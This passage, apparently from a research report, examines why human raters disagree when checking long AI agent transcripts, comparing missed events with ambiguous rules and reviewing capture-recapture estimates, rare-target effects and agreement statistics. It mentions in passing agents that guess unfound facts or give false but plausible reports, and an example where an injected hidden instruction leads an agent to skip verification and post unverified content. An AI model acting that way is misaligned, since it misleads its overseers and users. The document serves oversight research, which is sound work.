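The *LongRCA Bench* ratings could support a better test of length, because typical run length ranges from 51 steps in one group of tasks to more than 250 in another. If an analyst divided the 310 pairs into a shorter and a longer half, step agreement would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing only travel-planning runs, which make up 60% of the benchmark, would keep the kind of task constant but leave fewer pairs. If travel planning also makes up 60% of the runs with two ratings, the difference would have to be about 14 points.

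## Disagreement because a rater missed an event

Raters can agree almost perfectly with one another and still miss many errors, even in a text that takes less than four minutes to read. In *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), people checked 96 machine-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words and the summaries 139, far less than raters read in most studies of agent traces.

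### Three checks of the same summaries

Three freelancers first marked whether the story supported each sentence of a summary, following the sentence-by-sentence approach that Krishna and colleagues recommend. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence as unsupported. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, which many researchers would have accepted without further checks.

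Subbiah and colleagues suspected that the freelancers had missed errors, so they ran two more checks. In one, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on one label. In the other, three new freelancers judged each summary after reading a list of possible errors from GPT-4. The researchers then removed any errors they found to be invalid. The three checks together showed that 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful.

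| Who checked | What they judged | Fleiss' kappa | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | Each sentence | 0.85 | 35 |
| Researchers | Whole summary | 0.27 (before discussion) | 43 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | Whole summary | 0.23 | 50 |

The group with the highest agreement found the fewest unfaithful summaries. The kappas aren't strictly comparable, because one is for sentences and the others are for whole summaries. The way each group combined its labels also affected how many unfaithful summaries it found. All three researchers initially gave the same label to only 46% of summaries, but they then held a discussion in which anyone who had spotted an error could tell the other two. The first group of freelancers used a majority rule, which discarded any error that only one of them had noticed.

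The kappa of 0.85 may also make the first freelancers look more consistent than they were. In 21 of the 35 summaries they flagged, no sentence had all three marks. If the only flagged sentences had been one in each of the 35, kappa over about 500 sentences would have been roughly 0.74. The freelancers could also label a sentence as commentary, and easy agreement on that label may have raised the reported kappa.

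The errors that some checks missed were often small details or subtle changes in meaning. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her, but the summary has the same man do both. Only the freelancers who had GPT-4's suggestions caught this. It looks like a missed event, because few readers would defend the summary after comparing it with the story. However, Subbiah and colleagues relied on their own judgment that such errors are obvious once pointed out. They didn't report showing the first freelancers the evidence and asking them again.

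People can also accept a suggested error that isn't there. The freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions flagged 65 summaries, but 15 of those summaries turned out to be sound. In one case, GPT-4 argued that a character was not the victim of a curse because the curse was aimed at the character's father. The freelancers agreed, although the character describes being cursed too.

The kind of help raters get seems to matter. In a trial on 33 of the summaries, 25 of which were unfaithful, four freelancers working without help caught 12 of the unfaithful ones. Another four, who read a model's general critique of each summary, caught 9, and three who had a list of specific suspected errors caught 21. The groups were small, but a general critique may reassure raters, while a list of suspected errors gives them something to look up.

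### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture, the method for estimating missed bugs, works for these summaries too. The researchers flagged 43, and the first freelancers had flagged 24 of the same ones, or 56%. If the freelancers also caught 56% of all the unfaithful summaries, their 35 finds imply a total of about 63. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{35 \times 43}{24} \approx 63$$

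Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of errors that each group found, and $m$ is the number that both found. Together the groups had found 35 + 43 − 24 = 54 errors, so the estimate implies that about nine were still undiscovered. The check with GPT-4's suggestions then found six more. The true total could be higher than 60, because all three checks may have missed the same error.

The estimate is also uncertain because the counts are small. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version called the Chapman estimate, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. The result here is 62. Even if the two groups had worked independently and every summary had been equally hard, sampling error would leave a plausible range from 54, the number already found, to about 71.

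Gadrich and Katriel explain that the method requires the number of defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. Raters therefore have to list the violations they find in each transcript, because a verdict of "contains a violation" doesn't show whether two raters found the same ones. The counts for one transcript will often be too small to use. For example, if one rater finds three violations and the other finds two different ones, the basic formula divides by zero. Pooling the lists from many transcripts helps, as does adding raters. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors, which is more than most agent-trace studies assign to a run.

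### When the estimate is too low or too high

As in Wohlin and colleagues' software inspections, the estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everyone to find, because the errors that more than one rater finds are then mostly easy ones. The first freelancers' labels show signs of this problem.

All three of those freelancers agreed on a flagged sentence in 14 summaries, and exactly two did in another 21. These counts fit a model in which each freelancer independently has a two-in-three chance of catching an error. At least two of the three would then catch it 74% of the time, so their 35 finds would imply about 47 unfaithful summaries. The other checks raised the count to 60, so the freelancers had missed at least 25, about twice the 12 implied by the model. The calculation is rough because it treats each summary as having one error to find, but it suggests that people who work in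 the same way tend to overlook the same things. Comparing the freelancers with the researchers, who worked differently, gave a much better estimate.

One explanation comes from experiments on searching images. In *Errors in visual search*, people missed clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, but missed more of the hard-to-see targets consistently. A second rater, or a second reading, should therefore catch many of the random misses and fewer of the consistent ones. For example, another rater will probably see a log line that the first rater accidentally skipped, but both may fail to notice that an agent's report is false if it looks ordinary.

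Some versions of capture-recapture allow for some errors being harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists one of them, from the statistician Anne Chao, among the most effective estimators in software engineering. It adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number of errors already found, where $f_1$ is the number found exactly once and $f_2$ is the number found exactly twice. Subbiah and colleagues' figures imply that 12 unfaithful summaries were found in exactly one check and 28 in exactly two, so the estimate is 60 + 12²/56, or about 63. This is best read as a minimum, because no formula can count errors that every group was almost certain to miss.

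False alarms raise the estimate. Before the researchers removed the 15 false alarms, the freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions had 65 flags, 29 of which matched the first freelancers' 35, giving an estimate of 78 unfaithful summaries. Removing the false alarms lowers the estimate to 60. An estimate for agent traces would be inflated in the same way if two raters blamed neighboring steps for one mistake and an analyst counted their answers as separate findings.

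The most direct way to check such estimates is to plant a known number of errors. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused"* recounts two experiments by Briand and colleagues, in which groups of 12 and 13 professionals inspected software requirements documents. The researchers had put 15 to 29 real defects back into each document.

### Why people miss rare events

People tend to miss rare targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1% (cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

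People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them apart from other objects about as well as when targets were common, but they were much less willing to report one. The average shift in willingness was 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so this average may be too high.

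Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account in which people may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. For transcripts, this could matter more than the change in how much evidence people require. A rater who has just read twenty clean transcripts may stop opening long tool outputs and so miss any evidence in them.

The effect was larger in experiments that told people after each image whether they had been right. Transcript raters rarely get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how much rarity affects these raters. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting ambiguous items instead counted more of them as members of a category as clear examples became scarce. Raters applying a vague clause might likewise start to flag milder acts when serious violations are rare.

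Of these experiments, the one most like ordinary labeling work shows that extra raters don't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a study in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. One group mostly saw sets in which 10% of the cells were cancerous. These students were told the percentage and got no feedback after practice. They missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven students did no better.

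A majority vote can't correct errors that most raters make. If three raters each independently miss 51.1% of violations, their majority will miss about 52%. Accepting a flag from any one of them would reduce the miss rate to 13%, but would also include every rater's false alarms. The 13% is optimistic, because raters who all expect few violations are likely to miss the same ones.

In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 people label images of cells on a commercial platform. Participants received feedback on some of the images, and only 20% of the others were cancerous. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, rather than 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous images among the others but raised more false alarms. A team that reviews transcripts could similarly mix in known violations and tell raters afterwards which ones they had missed. However, *Comparing Breast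 Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

Experienced professionals also show the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 mammograms as one set. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the later review.

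One kind of target can also be rare even when targets in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, raters using a specification with dozens of clauses might reliably catch violations of the clauses that agents break every day but overlook a violation of one that agents almost never break.

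These results apply only partly to transcripts. Most of the experiments involved quick decisions about single images, and some of the misses came from a habit of answering "absent" too quickly. A rater who spends half an hour on a transcript before judging it has less opportunity to do this. But the same rater also makes hundreds of small decisions about which steps to read closely, and nearly all of those steps will be harmless. Expecting nothing to be wrong could therefore affect how the rater reads, even in a collection where half the transcripts contain a violation.

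### Attention during a long reading

People can also miss more events the longer they spend on a task. Laboratory tests of this, such as the brief-signal experiments that Klein and Feltmate review, present rare events in a repetitive stream. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* reports that these tests typically last from 40 minutes to several hours. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* notes that the decline in detection usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' raters typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on one agent run, which is long enough for such a decline.

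However, a transcript stays available while the rater is looking away. A rater whose mind wanders at step 60 can scroll back, but only after noticing the lapse. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical images also stay in view until the reader moves on, unlike the brief signals people watch for in other tasks. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes evidence that much of the decline comes from people becoming more cautious about reporting a signal, rather than less able to detect it.

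Code review is a closer comparison, because reviewers read text at their own pace and can go back. *First Come First Served* reports an experiment in which 106 reviewers checked a code change containing two planted bugs. The change was only five files of 44 to 63 lines each, yet 30 reviewers found neither bug. The reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, although the files were similar in size. About three-quarters of them didn't think a bug's position had affected whether they found it. Raters may therefore also fail to notice when their attention slips.

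The same paper cites research by Baum and colleagues that links working memory more strongly to finding defects whose evidence is spread across the code than to finding other defects. This suggests that a longer transcript should cause more misses when a rater has to connect distant steps, such as a spending limit at the start and a purchase near the end, than when a single step shows the whole violation.

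### People checking the work of agents

Studies of people overseeing agents suggest that people can also miss events because they accept a plausible account of the work instead of checking it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft, each with twelve people. In the first, an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts it guessed the child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six people noticed.

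In the second study, people judged an agent's finished answers using one of three summaries of its work, and could also open the full log. They recognized wrong answers in 9 of 23 cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a short text linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three summaries, so this ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A rater who follows an agent's reasoning step by step may find each step sensible and not check whether a required step is missing.

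The third study tested a display that combined the checklist with the full log. Accuracy was 77% with this display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much with twelve people. Those who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6), so confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts need a second look.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people working on programming tasks with an agent whose output sometimes contained silent defects. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. A record of which steps a rater opened would identify some misses caused by inadequate checks, but not those caused by misinterpretation.

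No published experiment seems to have planted known violations in long transcripts and measured how detection changes with length. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used errors the agent made on its own and did not vary the length of the log, and the code reviewers had only five short files. A direct test could keep the violation the same and add uneventful steps before it, after it, or between the two pieces of evidence that reveal it. Different raters would read each version, with enough time to finish. Researchers would need about 93 independent judgments at each length to reliably detect a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 50%.

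## Disagreement about what a rule means, and how to tell it from a missed event

Disagreement about what a rule means is easiest to study in short material, where raters have little to overlook.

### Evaluators who share a specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for places where a specification gives unclear or contradictory guidance. They had language models write requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. An answer can't fully follow that request and also give the board sound advice.

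Twelve models answered each request, and an automated process scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. Widely spread scores meant the models had resolved the conflict in different ways. More than 70,000 of the about 300,000 requests produced substantially different behavior across most of the models.

The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. The evaluators were also models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each read the complete Model Spec, one request and one answer, then labeled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Pairs of evaluators agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 48% agreement.

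These results don't show how often people, or even today's stronger models, would disagree about the Model Spec. Im's two human annotators agreed about policy compliance at a similar rate, but they were judging whole conversations against a different policy.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the Model Spec's principles. That is plausible, because an evaluator is unlikely to miss an event in a single request and answer. But the Model Spec is a long document, and an evaluator could have overlooked one of its clauses. A rater who has forgotten a rule may give the same verdict as one who reads it leniently. To find out why two raters disagree, we therefore need to show them the clause as well as the event.

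The failure rate depended heavily on how the evaluators' votes were combined. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models' answers failed on 9.7% of the requests when a majority of evaluators had to object, and on 49.4% when one objection was enough. A majority vote discards a lone objection whether or not it is right. The researchers also counted "ambiguous" as a failure, so these rates combine answers that broke a rule with answers the rules did not clearly cover.

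When all five answers to a request fail, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues suspect that the specification is at fault, because at least one of such varied answers should comply. A flaw shared by the models could also explain the failures, but it would tend to make their answers alike, and all five failed only 0.7% of the time on the requests where answers differed least. That rate may be low simply because those requests were easier.

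The test covered single answers. Raters of a long transcript must also settle other questions of interpretation, such as whether permission a user gave at the start still applies a hundred steps later. Measuring how people read a specification in such cases would require human ratings of long transcripts.

### Steps that only one expert flagged

In longer material, a difference of interpretation can look just like a missed event. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) built MP-Bench from 289 runs by teams of agents. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently judged every step of every run. For each step they flagged, they wrote what was wrong and what the agent should have done.

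Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, exactly two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. When one expert flagged a step, each of the other two had also flagged it 48% of the time on average.

In and colleagues regard these differences as legitimate. One analyst in their example thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code, so they blame different steps. This convincingly explains how experts can disagree, but it doesn't show that most of the flags raised by only one expert arose that way. The other two experts may have overlooked the step.

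The probability model can test whether misses alone could produce these figures. The test assumes that every flagged step was a real mistake and that everyone would have accepted it as one. The middle column below assumes that each expert independently notices 44% of mistakes. The last column assumes that 21% of mistakes are obvious and the rest are subtle, and that each expert notices 75% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones.

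| Experts who flagged the step | Observed | All mistakes equally easy to notice | Obvious and subtle mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% | 10% | 16% |
| Exactly two | 27.8% | 40% | 28% |
| Only one | 56.1% | 50% | 56% |

The model with one detection rate fits poorly, but the mixture of obvious and subtle mistakes fits almost perfectly, so the 56.1% could have arisen without any difference of perspective. The fit doesn't show that the experts missed things, since a model with three adjustable numbers can easily match three percentages. If the mixture were correct, all three experts would have overlooked about 41% of the mistakes.

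The experts' instructions suggest further explanations for the differences in their labels. In and colleagues describe the flagged steps as "failure-inducing," but the written instructions were to judge whether each action was correct or incorrect. A clumsy search may be incorrect without causing the run to fail, so two experts who judged it the same way could still have labeled it differently. Experts were also supposed to mark every repetition of a failure. If one expert marked only the first of four identical mistakes and another marked all four, their labels would differ on three steps even though both had noticed the problem and agreed that it was one.

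In and colleagues also support their view by reporting that a language model named different steps when they ran it three times on the same material. But a model that changes its answer when nothing else has changed looks more like a rater with momentary lapses than one with a settled perspective. They found more disagreement between different models than between repeated runs of one model, and the extra disagreement is better evidence of stable differences. The equivalent test for people would be to have each expert reread some of the material.

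Run length could provide another clue. The benchmark has 169 runs from a hand-built agent system, averaging 33 steps, and 120 from automatically assembled teams, averaging 8. Experts spent about 31 minutes on each longer run and 14 on each shorter one, or roughly 56 and 105 seconds per step. If less time per step led to more misses, single flags should be more common in the longer runs. An analyst could check this in the data that In and colleagues released, although the two groups also differ in how the agents worked.

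The most useful missing information is why an expert left a step unflagged. The MP-Bench experts explained the steps they flagged but did not have to explain why they left others unflagged, so an unflagged step could be one the expert read and thought was fine or one the expert didn't notice. The same gap affects *LongRCA Bench*, where raters often blamed steps more than 20 apart. In MP-Bench, showing each step flagged by only one expert to the other two would have separated many of these cases, but In and colleagues don't describe doing this.

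### Agreeing on the event but not on its name

Raters can also agree that an agent did something wrong but disagree about what kind of wrong it was. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 generated agent transcripts averaging nine turns, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe transcript has one label for the source of the risk (8 options), one for the way the agent failed (14 options), and one for the resulting harm (10 options).

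Five human reviewers audited the automatically generated labels. They changed only 5 verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe," but they corrected at least one of the finer labels in 129 of the 497 unsafe transcripts, or 26%. They made 165 corrections to about 1,500 finer labels. Because the reviewers were checking existing labels, they may have let debatable ones stand, so independent raters could disagree with each other more often than the reviewers made corrections.

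In one of the unsafe transcripts, a hidden instruction in the material an agent reads leads it to skip a verification step and post an unverified summary to Discord, a chat platform. Two raters could follow every step and still describe the failure differently, one as a skipped check and the other as the spread of unverified information. When several labels are plausible, Li and colleagues tell annotators to choose the one most central to the chain of causes. This produces one label per transcript, but raters may still disagree about which cause is central.

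Language models were also less accurate on the finer labels. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 73.7% of the transcripts as safe or unsafe. Among the unsafe ones, it matched the audited risk source 33.6% of the time and the audited failure mode 13.5% of the time. Some of the gap between those last two figures arises because there are 14 failure modes to choose from and only 8 risk sources. These figures measure a model's accuracy, not agreement between people, so they show only that the failure modes are hard to tell apart.

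In rule checking, it helps to record the event separately from the clause it breaks. If two raters find the same violation, but one cites a rule about verification and the other cites a rule about misinformation, an analyst who compares only the clause numbers will count two disagreements.

### Judging a passage that someone has already selected

One way to rule out missed events as a cause of disagreement is to give both raters the same passage. If they still disagree, they must have understood the passage or the labels differently, or a rater must have made a mistake in applying the labels. This test works best when the passage contains all the relevant evidence, because a rater may otherwise overlook context elsewhere in the transcript.

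Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, provide figures of this kind. They developed a three-level set of labels for what an agent is doing, from broad actions such as "planning" to narrow descriptions such as "recognize knowledge boundary." Two people labeled quotes from agent transcripts at each level:

| Level | Number of labels | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
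| Action | 10 | 85.9% | 0.81 |
| Sub-action | 46 | 48.4% | 0.44 |
| Narrowest category | 120 | 29.7% | 0.27 |

The quotes were the same at every level, so the fall in kappa from 0.81 to 0.27 can't come from missed events. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the fall isn't simply a result of fewer chance matches either. The most likely explanation is that the narrower labels overlap. When an agent notes that it can't run a server and will submit its work anyway, one rater may choose a label that fits the admission, and another may choose one that fits the decision to submit.

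The sample is small. Gao and colleagues report 90 quotes, but no whole number of matches out of 90 gives 85.9%. All three percentages fit a sample of 64, so the two people may have both labeled only 64 quotes. Even with 64, the gap in agreement between broad and narrow labels is far too large to be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether clearer definitions would help, this time using sentences from research papers about agents. Two of the researchers independently labeled 15 sentences, and their kappa was 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They then spent about 90 minutes discussing unclear definitions and wrote rules for the boundaries between labels. When they labeled 20 new sentences without discussion, kappa rose to 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions.

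Clarifying the definitions apparently improved agreement on new material, as it should if unclear definitions caused the earlier disagreement. But with 15 and 20 sentences, chance could explain much of the rise. The two researchers may also have developed a shared understanding that the written rules don't fully convey. Kappa for sub-actions was only 0.44 on the transcript quotes, so agreement on descriptions of agents in papers may be a poor guide to agreement on real transcripts.

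In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three professional data scientists read runs from a customer-service benchmark and a data-analysis benchmark and judged errors that a language model had already flagged. They labeled each flag "spot on," "correct location but poor reasoning" or "should not have flagged." Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 on the 15 runs that all three labeled.

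That is high compared with the 48% chance that a second MP-Bench expert had flagged the same step. This suggests that much of the disagreement in MP-Bench arose because experts had to find the mistakes themselves. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because they are different statistics from different tasks. The raters in Counsel had also practiced together, and a model may be most likely to flag the clearest errors, either of which could raise agreement.

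These raters rejected 287 of the model's 1,131 flags, or about a quarter, so they were not simply accepting its output. For another 289, they accepted the location but not the explanation. That is about a third of the flags whose location they accepted. Two raters who flag the same step may therefore have found different problems, so a study that counts matching step numbers as agreement should also compare the reasons.

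Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that raters reviewed only the errors that models had flagged. The raters' agreement therefore doesn't measure how many errors went unnoticed.

Pisupati and colleagues also removed many data-analysis tasks, partly because the instructions were unclear. In one task, the agent had to report average purchase amounts, but the instructions didn't specify the precision. The agent answered 400.75, while the reference answer was 400.7475035663338, and the automatic check marked the agent wrong. A rater could read both numbers correctly and still have no rule for deciding whether the agent's answer was acceptable. Removing such tasks makes sense when testing automated judges, but it also removes the cases where human raters would have disagreed about the rules.

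### What adjudication can't separate

Adjudication usually doesn't diagnose a disagreement, though it can appear to. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that edit code and then operate the resulting software through its screen. Reviewers annotated 214 attempts, and a second reviewer independently annotated 32 of them. The description of the procedure doesn't say whether the reviewers were people or models, so the results are most useful as an illustration of the method.

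The reviewers mostly agreed about what the agent had done. On six questions, such as whether it had looked at the relevant behavior on screen or checked the software after its last edit, they agreed in 28 to 32 of the 32 attempts. They agreed far less about several types of mistake, agreeing in 16 attempts on whether the agent had failed to gather relevant evidence, in 2 on whether it had misdiagnosed the problem, and in 1 on whether it had misinterpreted what it saw.

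One match in 32 is too few for carelessness to explain, since two reviewers picking at random from the three available labels would match about 11 times. The reviewers must have been using the labels in systematically different ways. Wang and colleagues report that many disagreements were about whether to write "not observed" or "unknown." If one reviewer wrote "not observed" whenever there was no sign of a mistake, and the other wrote "unknown" unless the evidence ruled a mistake out, they would disagree almost every time even if they read the attempts in the same way.

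The two reviewers differed on 110 labels across all the questions. Misdiagnosis and misinterpretation account for 61 of these, so one instruction about when to write "unknown" might have prevented much of the disagreement.

Adjudication changed the primary reviewer's label in 17 of the 110 disagreements (15%). These counts don't show how many disagreements came from missed events and how many from different interpretations of an instruction. The primary label would have stood if the second reviewer had missed something, and where an instruction had two reasonable readings, the adjudicator could have chosen either. Recording why the reviewers disagreed would separate the two causes and take the adjudicator little extra work.

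### Showing each rater the other's evidence

A more direct method is to ask the raters again. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators first gave a label and explained it. In a second round, they judged whether the explanations, including their own, supported the labels. If an annotator rejected their own explanation, the researchers treated the label as an error. If the annotator stood by it, the label could remain valid even when others had chosen a different one.

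Long transcripts need a slightly different procedure, because a rater who missed an event has no explanation to reconsider. For each disagreement, a researcher can show each rater the best evidence for the other side. The rater who did not flag the step sees the step, the clause and the reason for the flag. The rater who flagged it sees whatever might excuse the agent, such as an earlier message in which the user gave permission. Each rater then judges the step without knowing the other's new answer.

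If a rater found no violation by the coding agent that edited a file after its last test run, but accepts the violation when shown the edit, they probably missed the edit. A rater who still finds no violation probably reads the rule differently. It also helps to ask whether the rater noticed the edit originally, although people may not remember accurately.

Suppose two raters disagree about 40 steps, with one rater flagging each step and the other leaving it unflagged. The numbers in this example are all invented. After seeing the evidence, the raters respond as follows:

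| Rater who had not flagged the step | Rater who had flagged it | Steps | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes and accepts the violation | Holds | 21 | Missed event |
| Holds | Withdraws the flag | 5 | False alarm |
| Holds | Holds | 11 | Clause ambiguity |
| Changes and accepts the violation | Withdraws the flag | 3 | Unclear |

About half the disagreements appear to have been missed events, and just over a quarter appear to have come from the wording of a clause. But some raters may have changed their answers because the evidence sounded persuasive, as happened when freelancers in *STORYSUMM* accepted errors that GPT-4 had wrongly suggested. The procedure therefore needs a control for suggestion.

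The researcher can mix in false accusations, each consisting of a harmless passage and a plausible but mistaken reason for calling it a violation. Suppose the raters see 20 of these and accept 4, a rate of 20%. They would presumably also accept some of the real accusations that they would have rejected on the merits. In the table, raters accepted 21 + 3 = 24 of the 40 accusations. If $M$ is the number of genuine missed events, all of which raters accept, and they also accept 20% of the rest, then

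$$24 = M + 0.2\,(40 - M), \qquad M = \frac{24 - 0.2 \times 40}{1 - 0.2} = 20$$

The rater who flagged a step may also give in too easily and withdraw a correct flag. To measure this, the researcher can present clear violations with false excuses, such as a claim that the user had approved a deletion. Suppose raters withdraw 2 of 20 correct flags in this test. They withdrew 5 + 3 = 8 of the 40 disputed flags, so the same calculation gives (8 − 0.1 × 40) / 0.9, or about 4 false alarms.

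That leaves about 16 disagreements to attribute to the wording, compared with the 11 in which neither rater changed their mind. Without the controls, the study would have understated clause ambiguity by nearly a third, because it would have missed disagreements about meaning in which one rater persuaded the other.

The corrected figures are still rough. With 20 false accusations, the true acceptance rate could be from 8% to 42%, putting the number of missed events between about 13 and 23. With 80 false accusations and the same 20% rate, that range would narrow to 17 to 22. The correction also assumes that a false accusation is as persuasive as a reasonable argument about an ambiguous clause. The latter is probably more persuasive, in which case 20 is too high an estimate of the missed events.

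Raters can also refuse to change their ratings out of stubbornness. It would help to ask those who hold firm to write down how they read the clause, so the person who wrote the specification can say whether that reading is allowed. If both readings are reasonable, the specification needs revision, but if one contradicts the plain wording, the rater who holds it needs better instructions.

Researchers can reduce the pressure to agree by not telling raters that anyone flagged the passage. They can mix disputed steps with ordinary ones and ask whether each breaks a particular clause. If a rater now flags a step they passed over before, they probably missed it the first time, since no one has argued that it was a violation. This works less well when the evidence is scattered, because showing an early spending limit next to a late purchase already suggests what the problem might be.

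Researchers can then test the diagnosis by fixing the suspected cause. If a clause is ambiguous, rewriting it should raise agreement among new raters reading new transcripts, even if they get no extra time. If raters are missing events, rewriting the clause should make little difference, but extra time or a better way to search the transcript should raise agreement.

To measure the effect of length, researchers would need to apply this procedure to disagreements from both short and long transcripts. If length mainly causes raters to overlook events, a larger share of the disagreements from long transcripts should disappear once raters see the evidence. As in the test of detection rates, about 93 disagreements at each length would be enough to detect a rise in that share from 50% to 70%. Researchers would also need to count the disagreements per transcript, because both kinds could become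 more common while the share caused by ambiguous wording stays the same.

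## Which agreement statistics keep their meaning when violations are rare

Showing raters each other's evidence helps explain their disagreements, but a study also has to report how often they disagreed in the first place. When violations are rare, the common agreement statistics give very different figures for the same labels. Suppose two people each read 1,000 transcripts and flag 10 of them, and five of their flags fall on the same transcripts:

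| | Rater B: violation | Rater B: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: violation | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: no violation | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

### Five figures from one table

In the formulas below, $a$ is the number of transcripts both raters flagged, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers only one of them flagged, $d$ is the number both cleared, and $N$ is the total. As before, $A_o$ is raw agreement and $A_e$ is chance agreement. The average share of transcripts a rater flagged, $\pi$, is 0.01 here.

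| Statistic | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | $(a+d)/N$ | 0.99 | How often did the raters give the same verdict? |
| Cohen's kappa | $(A_o-A_e)/(1-A_e)$ | 0.49 | How far did they get from chance agreement toward perfect agreement? |
| Positive agreement | $2a/(2a+b+c)$ | 0.50 | If one rater flagged a transcript, how likely is it that the other did too? |
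| Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) | $2A_o-1$ | 0.98 | What would kappa be if raw agreement were the same but each rater flagged half the transcripts? |
| Gwet's AC1 | $(A_o-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, with $\gamma=2\pi(1-\pi)$ | 0.99 | How much agreement remains after allowing for lucky guesses on hard transcripts? |

Raw agreement is high because both raters cleared 985 of the transcripts. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes the same problem with rare medical findings and suggests measuring agreement on each label separately. Negative agreement, $2d/(2d+b+c)$, measures agreement on clean verdicts, just as positive agreement measures agreement on flags. Here it is 0.99, so the raters nearly always agreed about clean transcripts, but each rater cleared half of the transcripts that the other flagged.

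The next table keeps each rater at 10 flags and changes only how many they share:

| Shared flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 99.4% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two raters who never flag the same transcript still get an AC1 of 0.98. Kappa and positive agreement do depend on how many flags the raters share, but they are unstable. If the raters share two more flags and each has two fewer unshared flags, kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.70.

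A kappa from data like these should therefore be reported with a confidence interval. The 95% interval for positive agreement runs from about 0.26 to 0.74, and the interval for kappa is nearly the same, because only the 15 transcripts with at least one flag carry much information. At this flag rate, narrowing the kappa interval to 0.10 on either side would take roughly 7,000 transcripts.

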